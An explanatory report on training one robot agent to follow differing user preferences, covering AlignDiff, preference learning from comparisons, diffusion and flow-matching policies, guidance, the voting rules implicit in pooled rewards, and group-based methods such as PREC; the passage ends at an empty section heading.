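# Training one agent to match many people's preferences with behaviour-conditioned generative policies

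## The task and the tools it uses

Preference-conditioned control is the part of robot learning that aims to build a single agent that can do the same job in many ways and takes the user's choice among them as an input while it runs. Researchers train the agent once, and users can then change how it works as often as they like without retraining. The field draws on two older ones, reinforcement learning from human preferences, which uses people's comparisons of examples to learn what they want, and generative modelling, the technique behind image generators.

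In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to control the walker, a simulated two-legged robot that moves to the right across a floor. A user can set five attributes from 0 to 1: speed, torso height, stride length, preference for the left or right leg, and how human the movement looks. With torso height at 0.9, the walker hardly bends its knees, and at 0.1 it shuffles along close to kneeling. With human likeness at 0.9, it runs much as a person would, and at 0.5 it looks like somebody with an injured leg.

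Suppose two people share such a machine. One wants it to walk fast and upright with long strides, and the other wants it to move slowly and stay low. At night, when the rest of the house is asleep, the first person wants it to do the same job with short, slow steps and no longer cares how high its torso is. In the format that Dong and colleagues use, this night-time request is a target of perhaps 0.2 for speed and 0.2 for stride length, plus a mask, a list of zeros and ones, that switches off the other three attributes.

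Dong and colleagues name two difficulties, abstractness and mutability. Preferences are abstract because people know what they like when they see it but can rarely write it down as a formula. Some attributes do have one, such as the walker's speed and torso height, which the physics simulator can report. The simulator can't measure human likeness, so the team had to get labels for it from people. Preferences are mutable because they differ between people and shift over time, so an agent that needs retraining after every change is of little use to someone who wants different behaviour the same day. Researchers usually handle abstractness by asking people to compare behaviours, and mutability by using a generative model that accepts a condition at run time.

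### Agent, trajectory, reward, dataset

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and here it is the program that controls the walker. At each time step, it receives a state (the positions and speeds of the body parts) and returns an action (the torques at the joints). A trajectory is a sequence of states, with or without the actions, and a short trajectory is also called a clip. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives a probability distribution over actions for each state.

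In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also gives a reward at each step, a number for how good that step was. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. If each of three steps earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. Dong and colleagues replace the reward with the list of attributes, so the aim is to bring the attribute strengths the walker shows close to the requested ones, counting only the attributes that the mask leaves on.

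An offline dataset is a fixed set of recorded trajectories from which the agent learns without acting in the world. For the walker, the AlignDiff team rewrote the benchmark's reward function, drew target speeds and heights at random, trained 32 policies and recorded 3.2 million time steps of their behaviour. The different ways of walking that a user can later request come from those 32 policies.

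Many algorithms learn to estimate how much future reward an action will bring. When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, this estimate can be far too high for actions that the data lack, and the agent cannot try them to find out. In *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) describe this as the central challenge of the offline setting. Generative models are attractive partly because they learn which trajectories the dataset contains and need no such estimate.

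### Learning from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written reward with one fitted to human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. Its system runs three processes at the same time. The policy produces trajectories and trains on a predicted reward. A person compares pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them, in which case the software discards the pair. A network fits the reward function to all the answers so far.

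The experiments with real people needed only half an hour to five hours of feedback, covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour nobody quite knows how to write a reward for.

The step from "she picked the left clip" to a number goes through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Give each clip a score s, which for Christiano and colleagues is the sum of predicted rewards over the clip. Then

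P(first clip chosen) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give a probability of 2.23 / (2.23 + 1.35), or 0.62. Scores of 10.8 and 10.3 also give 0.62, because only the difference matters. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

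Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer the unknown scores from the known choices. For each pair, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.47 if she chose the first clip and 0.97 if she chose the second; a tie counts half of each. Lowering the total penalty pushes two scores apart where people choose consistently and keeps them together where the answers split. But if the labels come from people who want different things, the network learns an averaged reward, in which an even split between two camps looks the same as indifference.

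Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make some mistakes when the better clip is obvious. This changes the 0.62 only slightly, to 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.05 = 0.61, but it caps the model's confidence at 95% for two clips with very different scores.

In AlignDiff, the judges answer a separate question for each attribute, so the same formula produces five scores per clip instead of the one in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 scheme. Scores alone do not control the walker. In the 2017 scheme, a reinforcement learning algorithm has to train a policy on the fitted reward, and if the preference changes, the reward changes and the policy needs more training.

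### Diffusion models and flow matching

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates data by removing noise step by step. Training needs only recorded examples, and each round of it is simple:

1. Take an example, pick a noise level at random, and mix in that much random noise.
2. Ask the network to predict the noise, given the noisy version and the level.
3. Adjust the network to shrink the squared difference between its prediction and the noise that went in.

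A clip of the walker might include a forward speed of 1.0. At a middle noise level, the recipe multiplies this number by 0.8 and adds 0.6 times a random draw. If the draw is −0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The network receives 0.5 and should output the draw, −0.5. Subtracting the noise and dividing by 0.8 then recovers the original speed as (0.5 + 0.3) / 0.8 = 1.0.

In practice the network cannot determine the draw, because many originals could have led to 0.5, and the prediction that minimises the squared penalty is an average over all of them. Removing all the noise in one go would therefore produce a blur between plausible clips. Instead, generation starts from pure noise and proceeds in small steps, each of which predicts the noise and removes some of it. Early steps settle the broad character of the clip and later ones its details. The starting noise differs each time, so across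 many runs the samples spread over the kinds of clip in the dataset. The usual policy network cannot do this because it outputs a bell curve around one action. Where the data show some people passing an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it tends to aim between the two.

*Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced flow matching, which trains a network to predict a velocity that carries a noise sample towards a data example. On the commonly used straight path, that velocity is the example minus the noise. To generate a sample, one starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities in a few steps.

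Diffusion's noising paths are a special case of this framework. The practical difference between flow and diffusion models is speed. Nahim and colleagues report that flow models often need only one to five network evaluations per sample, while diffusion models often need tens or hundreds.

### Planners and policies

Either kind of model can generate different things for an agent. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) gives the usual division between diffusion planners, which model the current state and the states that follow, perhaps with their actions, and diffusion policies, which model the next action directly, given the state.

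A planner also needs a way to turn its plan into movement. In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022), the model generates only states. A second, smaller network, the inverse dynamics model, takes two neighbouring states of the plan and outputs the action that leads from the first to the second. Both are trained on the same recordings. Ajay and colleagues left actions out of the plan because actions such as joint torques change abruptly from moment to moment and are harder to model than the smoother path of the body. In their comparison, planning over states did significantly better than planning over states and actions together.

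The agent then carries out only the first action, observes where it ended up, and plans again. This method, called receding-horizon control, keeps errors from building up but requires a full round of denoising for every action.

Planners are appealing for gaits because they generate a whole stretch of walking, and attributes such as stride length and limping show up over many time steps rather than in a single torque. Policies that output actions directly usually need less computation to run. Some policies now output a sequence of actions at once, which blurs the distinction, but they still count as policies here because they don't generate future states.

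### Classifier-free guidance

Handing the network a condition, such as "speed 0.9", while it trains on clips with that speed is enough to make a conditional model. The samples often follow the condition only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a cheap way to strengthen it, originally for images. During training they blank out the condition at random for a fraction of the examples, so that one network learns two jobs: predicting the noise with the condition and predicting it without. At generation time they run it both ways and combine the answers:

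guided prediction = (1 + w) × conditioned prediction − w × unconditioned prediction.

If the conditioned prediction for one number in a noisy plan is 0.4 and the unconditioned prediction is 0.2, then with w = 1.5 the guided prediction is 2.5 × 0.4 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. The condition raises the prediction by 0.2, and guidance raises it by a further 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. With w = 0 there is no guidance, and the prediction stays at 0.4.

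Bayes' rule explains why this works. The difference between the two predictions is, up to a scale factor, the direction in which the condition becomes easier to recognise from the noisy sample. Following that direction favours samples in proportion to their ordinary conditional probability times a second factor, the probability of recognising the condition in them, raised to the power w. For example, two gaits might be equally likely given the request "fast", but an observer would recognise the first as fast with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. At w = 1.5, the second factor favours the first gait by 1.8 to the power 1.5, or about 2.4 to 1. Ho and Salimans note that this reading holds exactly only for perfect predictions. The difference between two learned predictions need not correspond to any classifier, so the formula is best thought of as inspired by the argument and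 justified by results.

In images, stronger guidance makes samples clearer examples of their class but less varied. In control, it can cause a worse failure, because the guided value of 0.7 lies outside the range between the two predictions and a body may not be able to move that way. Dong and colleagues found that smaller values of w made the agent slower to switch attributes but gave more reliable trajectories, while larger values made it switch faster but sometimes produced plans that no robot could carry out. They then used w = 1.5 for all their robots. Ajay and colleagues claim that their method runs no risk of drifting away from the data, but I think this fits a model that samples without guidance much better than one that extrapolates.

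Papers write the formula in two ways, and the same weight gives different results in each. Ajay and colleagues start from the unconditioned prediction and add ω times the difference between the conditioned and unconditioned predictions, so their ω equals 1 + w. *Muninn* (2026), a paper on making trajectory diffusion models faster, reports the same setting as both w = 0.6 and a "guidance scale" of 1.6. In the example above, using AlignDiff's w = 1.5 as ω gives 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 instead of the intended 0.7. The rest of this report uses w as Ho and Salimans defined it.

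### From trajectory planners to robot policies

Planning with diffusion models began with Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Before that, the common approach was to learn a model of the physics and pass it to a separate optimiser, which often produced plans that exploited the model's errors. Janner and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model, Diffuser, on whole trajectories of states and actions, and planned by sampling from it. To get high reward, they trained a second network to predict a trajectory's return and adjusted each denoising step to raise the prediction. Because the diffusion model is trained without the reward, it can be reused with a different one. The woman with the walker needs this flexibility, but she also needs a reward that captures her wishes.

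Ajay and colleagues removed the second network with their Decision Diffuser later in the same year. They fed the condition directly into the diffusion model and used classifier-free guidance. The condition could be a return, a constraint or a skill, and they showed that conditions can be combined. In one demonstration, each training trajectory of a small navigating robot ended either inside a large circle or outside a smaller one with the same centre. Given both conditions at once, the model produced paths that ended in the ring between the circles.

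Many planners followed. *Diffusion Model for Planning* (Ubukata, Li and Tei, 2024) reviewed 41 papers published up to May 2024 and found that the number of papers had risen steeply since 2023. Most of this work aimed for higher returns, longer plans or faster sampling. Of the 17 general planning studies in the review's main table, AlignDiff is the only one whose stated problem is the diversity of human preferences. It goes beyond the Decision Diffuser by conditioning on attribute strengths, learned from human comparisons, together with the mask.

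Later experiments have cast doubt on some of the early design choices. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models and found that drawing several unguided plans and picking the best can beat guided sampling. They tested on standard offline benchmarks, where every plan is judged by the same reward. The result may well differ for rare requests, because few unguided plans will happen to be slow, low and short in stride all at once. AlignDiff guides the sampling and then picks the candidate whose predicted attributes are closest to the request.

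Recent work has moved towards large robot policies that output actions directly. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built a vision-language-action model by adding a flow-matching part that generates motor commands to a pretrained model of images and text. It takes camera images, the robot's joint angles and a command in plain language, and generates the next 50 actions in ten integration steps, fast enough to control a robot at up to 50 actions a second. They trained it on over 10,000 hours of robot data, including their own data from 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups. Users tell such a robot what to do in a sentence, instead of setting five numbers and a mask as they did for the walker.

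## Deciding between one average policy, several policies and one adjustable policy

An adjustable policy takes more work to build than a single average one. To build an average policy, a team pools everyone's preference comparisons, fits one reward to them and trains the policy on that reward. This is enough when people mostly want the same thing. When they don't, the outcome depends on how the fitting step combines conflicting answers, and most teams never choose that rule deliberately.

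### The voting rule inside a pooled reward

Suppose people compare clips of the walker at three speeds. 60% of them rank fast over medium over slow, and the other 40% rank medium over slow over fast. Everyone answers according to their own ranking, and the training data do not record who gave which answer. Fast beats medium in 60% of the answers and slow in 60%, so its win rates sum to 1.2. Medium beats fast in 40% and slow in all of them, for a sum of 1.4. Slow beats fast in 40% and never beats medium, for a sum of 0.4. A reward fitted to these answers puts medium first, although 60% of the people prefer fast to it.

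Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the same thing happens in general. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to pooled answers ranks the options by Borda count, the average probability that an option wins against the others. The theorem covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that influences an answer but is not given to the model as input. Here, the relevant hidden context is the judge's identity.

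Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that an option whose observed win rates add up to a higher total must end up with a higher score. Training moves the scores until each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed ones, and the predicted total rises with the score. In the example, the scores are about 1.55 for medium, 1.24 for fast and 0 for slow. The model predicts that medium beats fast 58% of the time, when it won only 40% of the answers, and that medium beats slow 82% of the time, when it won them all. Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to 1.4, as the observed rates do.

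The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give any score to any option. None of these quite holds in practice, and the second matters a good deal. If some kinds of clip appear more often than others, the Borda count weights each opponent by its frequency. Medium's advantage over fast comes entirely from comparisons with slow clips, which medium wins 100% of the time and fast wins 60% of the time. Against all other clips, fast's win rate is 10 percentage points higher. Medium therefore comes first only if slow clips make up more than a fifth of the clips that people see. A team that recorded less slow walking could end up with a fast agent even if people's preferences were the same.

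Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness in which adding close copies of one option can shift the scores of the others. A weighted version of the penalty reduces this effect by discounting crowded regions, but somebody still has to decide which options count as close. The same paper also reports that a reward that is linear in fixed features can rank one option above another even when every judge prefers the second, because getting that pair wrong lets it fit the other comparisons better.

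Even cleaning the data can change the winner. When people disagree, many developers of language models replace their answers with the majority's answer before fitting. This turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majority votes an option wins. Fast wins both of its head-to-head votes, so it now comes first.

Medium may still be the better choice. If everyone values their favourite speed at 1 and their least favourite at 0, and the fast camp values medium at x, then fast has an average value of 0.6 and medium has 0.4 + 0.6x. Medium is therefore better whenever x is above one third, but the comparisons are the same whatever x is. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Pooling does recover it if people differ from the average by random amounts with the same spread for every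 option. Pooling fails when a minority cares far more than the majority. In their example, a college-advice chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because it is trained mostly on the answers of well-off students, who mildly prefer not to read about it.

### The incentive to misreport

A Borda count also rewards people for exaggerating. Each member of the fast camp who falsely ranks medium last takes away some of medium's wins against slow. If 20% of all judges do this (a third of the fast camp), medium's total falls to 1.2 and ties with fast. If more do, the agent walks fast.

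Knowing who gave which answer does not remove the problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that fit a separate reward to each labeller and then maximise the average. It shows that, in the worst case, one dishonest labeller among many can make the result nearly worthless. In the proof, the labeller overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

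Methods that give no labeller a reason to lie achieve, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare with k labellers. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classical result that any voting rule with this property must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the median of the labellers' fitted rewards. It leaves only a small incentive to lie, but this guarantee needs extra assumptions about the task and the data.

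An adjustable policy gives judges less reason to answer falsely. In AlignDiff, judges say which clip is faster, and a judge who likes slow walking gains little from a false answer if she can ask for a speed of 0.2.

### Telling disagreement from error

An averaged reward treats a 60–40 split between two groups with firm, opposing preferences the same as a 60–40 split among people who can barely tell the clips apart. Averaging ignores some people's preferences in the first case, but it is right in the second because it cancels out mistakes.

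If each person answers only one question, the data cannot show whether people fall into separate camps or all choose at random with the same probabilities. A second answer from each person usually can. Suppose each judge compares fast with medium and then fast with slow. In the two-camp example, each judge picks fast both times or neither time. If instead everybody independently picked fast with probability 0.6, then 48% of the judges would pick it exactly once. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of types in a population. It is therefore useful to record who gave each answer and to ask everyone more than one question.

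Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a test for data that lack this record. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each option a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In the simpler version, this is a normal distribution. If two options' means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that the option with the higher mean wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 59%. The model can therefore fit a split vote by widening the distributions instead of moving the means closer together.

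They tried it on a public set of chatbot comparisons in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The visible features explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two together, a drop that reflects the mix of two standards. On prompts that try to trick a chatbot, the ordinary reward learned from the pooled data preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of their spread of scores cut this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

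However, the spread doesn't show why people's judgments differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues count random human error as hidden context too, so a wide curve over the fast clips could mean that the judges have two different preferences or that they were tired. A team can use the spread to decide where to look, but then has to ask people again to find the cause.

Two recent methods try to handle mixed answers during training. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents TriTrust-PBRL, which learns one shared reward and a trust value for each annotator. The trust value multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. At full trust, the annotator still has a 62% chance of picking the first of the two earlier clips, which scored 0.8 and 0.3. At a trust of 0, the chance is 50%, so the annotator's answers have no effect on the reward. At −1, it is 38%, and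 each answer counts as its opposite. During training, an annotator's trust rises when their answers agree with the current reward and falls when they contradict it.

The reward and the trust values therefore depend on each other, and reversing the signs of the reward and all the trust values together fits the data equally well. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two solutions by starting with equal trust in every annotator and a reward of zero, so that the first update works like a majority vote. In simulations, this found the correct reward in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one who always reversed the right answer, but never with one reliable annotator and three reversers. Policies trained this way with one reverser among four simulated annotators reached about 85% success on a manipulation task where standard training stayed near zero.

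This is a strong result for a team that wants to remove sabotage or confusion, but a warning for a team whose annotators include a real minority. If most annotators like the walker to favour its right leg and a few consistently like the left, the method can't distinguish those few from saboteurs on this question. It would give them negative trust and count each of their answers as a vote for the right leg. The slow-walking camp would fare little better. Once the shared reward puts fast first and medium second, it contradicts two of that camp's three judgements. This pushes the camp's trust below zero, so the model reverses even the judgement that both camps share. Hosseini and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this harm because they simulated reliable, random and contrary annotators, all measured against one true reward.

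*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows for several standards of judgement. Its model has a shared network that processes the clip, followed by four reward networks called experts. Another small network sets each expert's weight based on the clip. If two experts score a clip 1.0 and 0.2 and their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the clip's score is 0.76. An extra penalty keeps the model from sending every clip to the same expert.

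Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE on real people's labels, with 100 annotators for the simulated walking and maze tasks. On six walking and running datasets, policies trained on PrefMoE's reward averaged 84.3, where 100 is expert performance, compared with 77.4 for the same model with a single expert. The gap was negligible with ten annotators and grew as the number rose to 100. When they reversed a further 30% of the labels, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and the single-expert model kept 74%. On five manipulation tasks, PrefMoE's average gain was only about one point, and it scored lower on two of them.

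But the weights depend only on the clip, not on the person. Two people who disagree about the same clip get the same score for it, so a minority keeps its influence only where its taste shows up on particular kinds of clip. When preferences conflict directly, such as left leg against right leg, the model still has to average them. The test scores don't show this, because they measure how well the body runs or finishes the task, not whether any annotator liked the result. Both methods produce a better single policy, but users still can't ask it for different behaviour.

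### One policy for each group of similar people

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) presents PREC, a method that sorts users into a few groups while learning what each group likes, then trains one policy per group. The company that deploys the robot picks the number of groups.

In its first stage, PREC uses no preference labels. It trains an encoder network on all users' recorded trajectories to predict how the state changes after each action, which teaches the encoder how the body moves. PREC then freezes the encoder so that mistaken labels cannot distort it later.

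In the second stage, each user marks clips as good or bad, which is simpler than comparing two. For every group, a small network called a decoder turns the encoder's output into a reward for each step. The average reward over a clip, passed through an S-shaped function, gives the probability that a member of the group would call the clip good. Training then alternates between two steps, in a variant of a standard procedure called expectation-maximisation:

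1. For each user, work out how probable their labels are under each group's decoder, and put the user in the group that explains them best.
2. Retrain each decoder on the labels of everyone, giving its own members a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.05.

A user's three labels might have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 under group A's decoder, with a product of 0.50, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 under group B's, with a product of 0.12. If both groups were equally likely at the start, the probability that she belongs to group A is 0.81. PREC then assigns her to group A until the next round, and it runs eight rounds in total.

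The small weight for outsiders is the "leak" in what Kim and colleagues call leaky expectation-maximisation. Without it, a group that briefly shrinks to two or three users would train its decoder on very few labels and could fit those users' mistakes. But the leak also dilutes a small group's own labels. If 30 users give equal numbers of labels, a group of ten gets 9% of its training weight from outsiders, and a group of two gets 41%. Kim and colleagues proved that each round improves or preserves a single objective, so its value converges, but the procedure may not find the best grouping.

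Finally, PREC relabels all the recorded data with each group's reward and trains a policy for each group by offline reinforcement learning. These policies take no preference signal as input.

#### What the tests found

The tests used four simulated bodies, including a two-legged walker. The 30 users were scripts, each with its own weights on three qualities. For the walker, these were energy efficiency, a stable posture and a regular gait. A script labelled a clip good if its weighted score exceeded 0.5. Each user labelled 50 clips for the walker and for a one-legged hopper, and 100 for each of the other two bodies. To imitate human error, Kim and colleagues also ran versions in which they altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

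Each user's satisfaction with the policy that served them was scored, and the results were summarised in three ways. Utilitarian welfare is the mean over all users. Egalitarian welfare is the mean over the worst-off 30%, nine people here. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which drops when satisfaction is unequal. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a higher mean than scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 (0.70 against 0.67), but a lower geometric mean (0.62 against 0.66).

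When the labels were clean, PREC with three or five groups scored best on all three measures for all four bodies, and the pattern largely held with altered labels. It beat a single pooled policy, a separate policy for each user, and reward models that take a learned code for each user as an extra input, including Variational Preference Learning. Kim and colleagues give the plausible explanation that 50 labels are too few to determine one person's reward or code, while the pooled labels of 30 people contradict each other.

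PREC also grouped users better than methods that fit each user separately and then sort them. With five groups, it scored 0.54 on a measure of how cleanly groups separate, where 1 is the best possible. The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had direct access to the three qualities behind the users' answers. With two groups, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.64 and 0.62. Removing the leak lowered the welfare of the worst-off users on all four bodies, including a drop from 0.48 to 0.36 on the walker. In these tests, small groups gained more from the extra data than they lost through dilution.

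PREC's lead depends on labels being scarce. On the hopper, Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user from 10 to 500. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC was clearly ahead overall, although the pooled policy did as well as any other method for the worst-off users when labels were few. The pooled policy lost that advantage between 100 and 500 labels, as conflicts in the data increased. At 500 labels, a separate policy for each user had the highest mean and geometric mean.

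PREC also satisfied users unevenly. On the four-legged body, the worst-off 30% averaged 0.17, compared with 0.47 for all users. Scripted users who weigh three fixed qualities are easier to group than real people, whose tastes may not reduce to a weighted sum. Kim and colleagues say their next step is to test with real people and physical robots.

#### The case for having few policies to check

Kim and colleagues would still prefer one policy per group when labels are plentiful, because somebody has to check every policy before people use it. They give the example of powered leg exoskeletons for medical use, for which the US Food and Drug Administration requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Repeating that work for every wearer's policy would be impractical, but doing it for three or five might not be.

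The argument against per-user training is convincing. Its implications are less clear for a single adjustable policy, which is one network but can behave in far more ways than five fixed policies. Kim and colleagues did not include such a policy in their comparison, so their results don't show whether people would be happier with a few group policies or one adjustable policy.

There is some theoretical support for using a small number of policies. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), a paper on language models, treats a preference as a list of weights on fixed reward functions. It proves that a policy trained for one list can be close to the best for many others, so a small portfolio of policies can cover a continuous range of trade-offs. For example, if each reward lies between 0 and 1, moving a tenth of the weight from one reward to another changes any policy's total by at most 0.1,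 so the old best policy falls behind the new best by at most 0.2. The preferences of PREC's scripted users are also weights on fixed rewards. A portfolio helps less when people want opposite things, or want something that none of the fixed rewards measures.

### Which option fits which situation

A single policy trained on everyone's pooled preferences is a sensible default when repeated questions show that disagreements come mostly from error. The trust values of TriTrust-PBRL or the experts of PrefMoE can then make that policy more robust. If the disagreement is real but people's tastes are stable and fall into a few types, training one policy per group makes good use of scarce labels.

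The couple who share the walker fit neither description, because there are only two of them and one wants different behaviour at night than during the day. A fixed policy for each person would not suit her at night. PREC could in principle let her switch to another group's policy, but one of its three or five policies would have to produce a slow walk with short strides. An adjustable policy lets her change the behaviour directly, provided that the attributes describe what she wants and the recorded data contain it.

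| Option | Labels needed | Cost of a new user | Minority users | Ease of validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled policy | Few per person, because all labels train one reward | None | Get a compromise or the majority's choice | Easiest: one policy with no settings |
| One policy per group (PREC) | 50 to 100 per person in tests with 30 users | Enough labels to choose a group, with no new training | Served well if enough others share their taste | Moderate: one check per group |
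| One policy per user | Many: ahead on average with 500 per person on the hopper | A full set of labels and a new training run | Served well if they give enough labels | Hardest: a new check for every person |
| One adjustable policy (AlignDiff) | A shared set of comparisons for each attribute, then none per person | The user chooses settings | Served if the attributes and the data cover their request | One network, but many combinations of settings |

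## Choosing the form in which a preference is given to the agent

An adjustable policy needs an input that expresses the user's preference. AlignDiff takes a list of target strengths and a mask. Other researchers have used weights, a single number, a ranked list of requirements, a learned code or plain words. These forms differ in what they let the user ask for, who has to name the ways behaviour can vary, and which labels training needs.

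| Form | What a night-time request to the walker might look like | Who names the axes | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named attributes | Speed 0.2, stride length 0.2, ignore the rest | The builder | Comparisons of clips for each attribute |
| Weights over objectives | 80% quietness, 20% speed | The builder, who writes a reward for each objective | None, if software can measure every objective |
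| One scalar | Risk 0.1 | The builder, who picks a single axis | None, if software can measure a cost at every step |
| Ranked list | Don't fall; then be quiet; then be quick | Whoever writes the costs, possibly after training | None, but every requirement needs its own cost function |
| Learned code | A list of numbers inferred from her earlier choices | Nobody | Choices from many users, then some from each new one |
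| Words | "Walk quietly, people are asleep" | The user | Recordings paired with descriptions |

### Named attributes

People who can't write down a formula for the walk they want can still ask a robot to take smaller steps. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) builds a reward function that accepts such requests. A relative behavioural attribute is a property, such as step size or softness, that one clip can show more strongly than another. The system learns the attributes once, and any number of users can then ask for more or less of each.

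RBA-Global, one of two versions, gives every clip a score on every attribute. The agent's builders, rather than its users, order clips by each attribute, for instance from the softest walk to the heaviest. A network, which serves as the attribute strength model, learns the scores from these orderings through the Bradley-Terry formula, with "which clip shows more softness?" in place of "which clip is better?".

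A second network, the reward function, takes a list of target strengths and gives more reward to clips whose strengths are closer to the target. Training it requires no further human labels. The software draws three clips from the dataset, uses the strengths of one as the target, and labels whichever of the other two is closer to it as better. If the target is −1.5 for softness and 2.0 for step size, a clip at (−1.0, 1.5) is 0.7 away and a clip at (0.5, 2.0) is 2.0 away, so the first is labelled better.

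Instead of scores, RBA-Local's reward function takes the clip that the user has just watched, one attribute and a direction. It gives higher rewards to clips that change this attribute by the smallest noticeable amount and leave the others alone. The input stays the same size however many attributes there are, so builders can keep adding new ones. But the agent's behaviour can change only in small steps. The training data are also harder to collect, because builders have to find pairs of clips that differ by one small change, and people may disagree about what counts as small.

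#### Asking for more or less

The agent shows a clip, and the user either accepts it or asks for more or less of an attribute. The software changes the input to the reward function, the agent searches for behaviour with a high reward, and the user watches the result. With RBA-Global, the software runs a binary search on each attribute. If the scores in the dataset run from 0 to 16, it starts at 8. If the user asks for more, it tries 12, and if the user then asks for less, it tries 10. Three answers narrow the range to an eighth of its original width, without the user having to see a score.

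Guan and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated tasks with nine attributes in total:

- a two-legged walker, with step size and softness of movement;
- a robot arm that lifts objects, with speed and instability;
- a car that changes lanes, with sharpness of steering and distance to the car behind;
- a snake, with the width of its bends, the compression of its body and its speed.

The tests used 20 target behaviours per task, none of them in the dataset. A trial succeeded if the agent came within a set tolerance of the target in at most 500 rounds of feedback. The tolerance split each attribute's range into roughly five to ten steps. On the walker, a script played the user and judged softness from the speed of the body and of the feet as they landed.

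RBA-Global reached 85% to 100% of the targets, depending on the task, after an average of three to four requests. RBA-Local reached 55% to 95% after five to twelve. Guan and colleagues sum this up as about ten rounds of feedback. As a baseline, they ran a system that learned a new reward for each target from plain comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues had done. It needed 85 to 162 answers on three of the tasks, and on the snake it reached only one target in 20.

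The comparison leaves out the work of learning the attributes. RBA-Global learned two attributes from about 200 labelled clips, and RBA-Local needed about 200 pairs. If labelling a clip takes as long as answering a comparison, then on the walker, 200 labels plus four requests per person is less total work than 85 comparisons per person once there are three or more users. For a single user with a single wish, plain comparisons would have taken less work.

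Both versions did worse near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one failed trial, the software raised the walker's target score for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps did not get longer and the search got stuck. The scores followed the true strengths well even at the extremes, so Guan and colleagues attribute the failures to the reward function, which has to learn a different ordering of clips for every possible target, while the attribute strength model has to learn only one per attribute. With a tolerance five to ten times finer, RBA-Global's success rate fell to between 55% and 80%.

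#### Why every request means new optimisation

As in the 2017 scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a changed reward requires more training, because the policy that did best under the old scores may do badly under the new ones. The agent must finish this training before showing the user the next clip, so ten requests require ten rounds of training. Skills learned beforehand can shorten the training. In the comparison-based system, for example, Guan and colleagues skipped reinforcement learning. They sampled many trajectories from the policies that had produced the dataset and showed the one with the highest reward. This method is fast, but it can only find behaviour that those policies already produce.

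Guan and colleagues also considered training one policy that takes the attribute strengths directly as input. They chose a reward function instead because many kinds of optimiser can use it, and because earlier experiments suggested that learning a reward first and a policy afterwards is more robust. AlignDiff does train a policy that takes the strengths as input, so a new request requires only another round of sampling.

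### Weights over objectives

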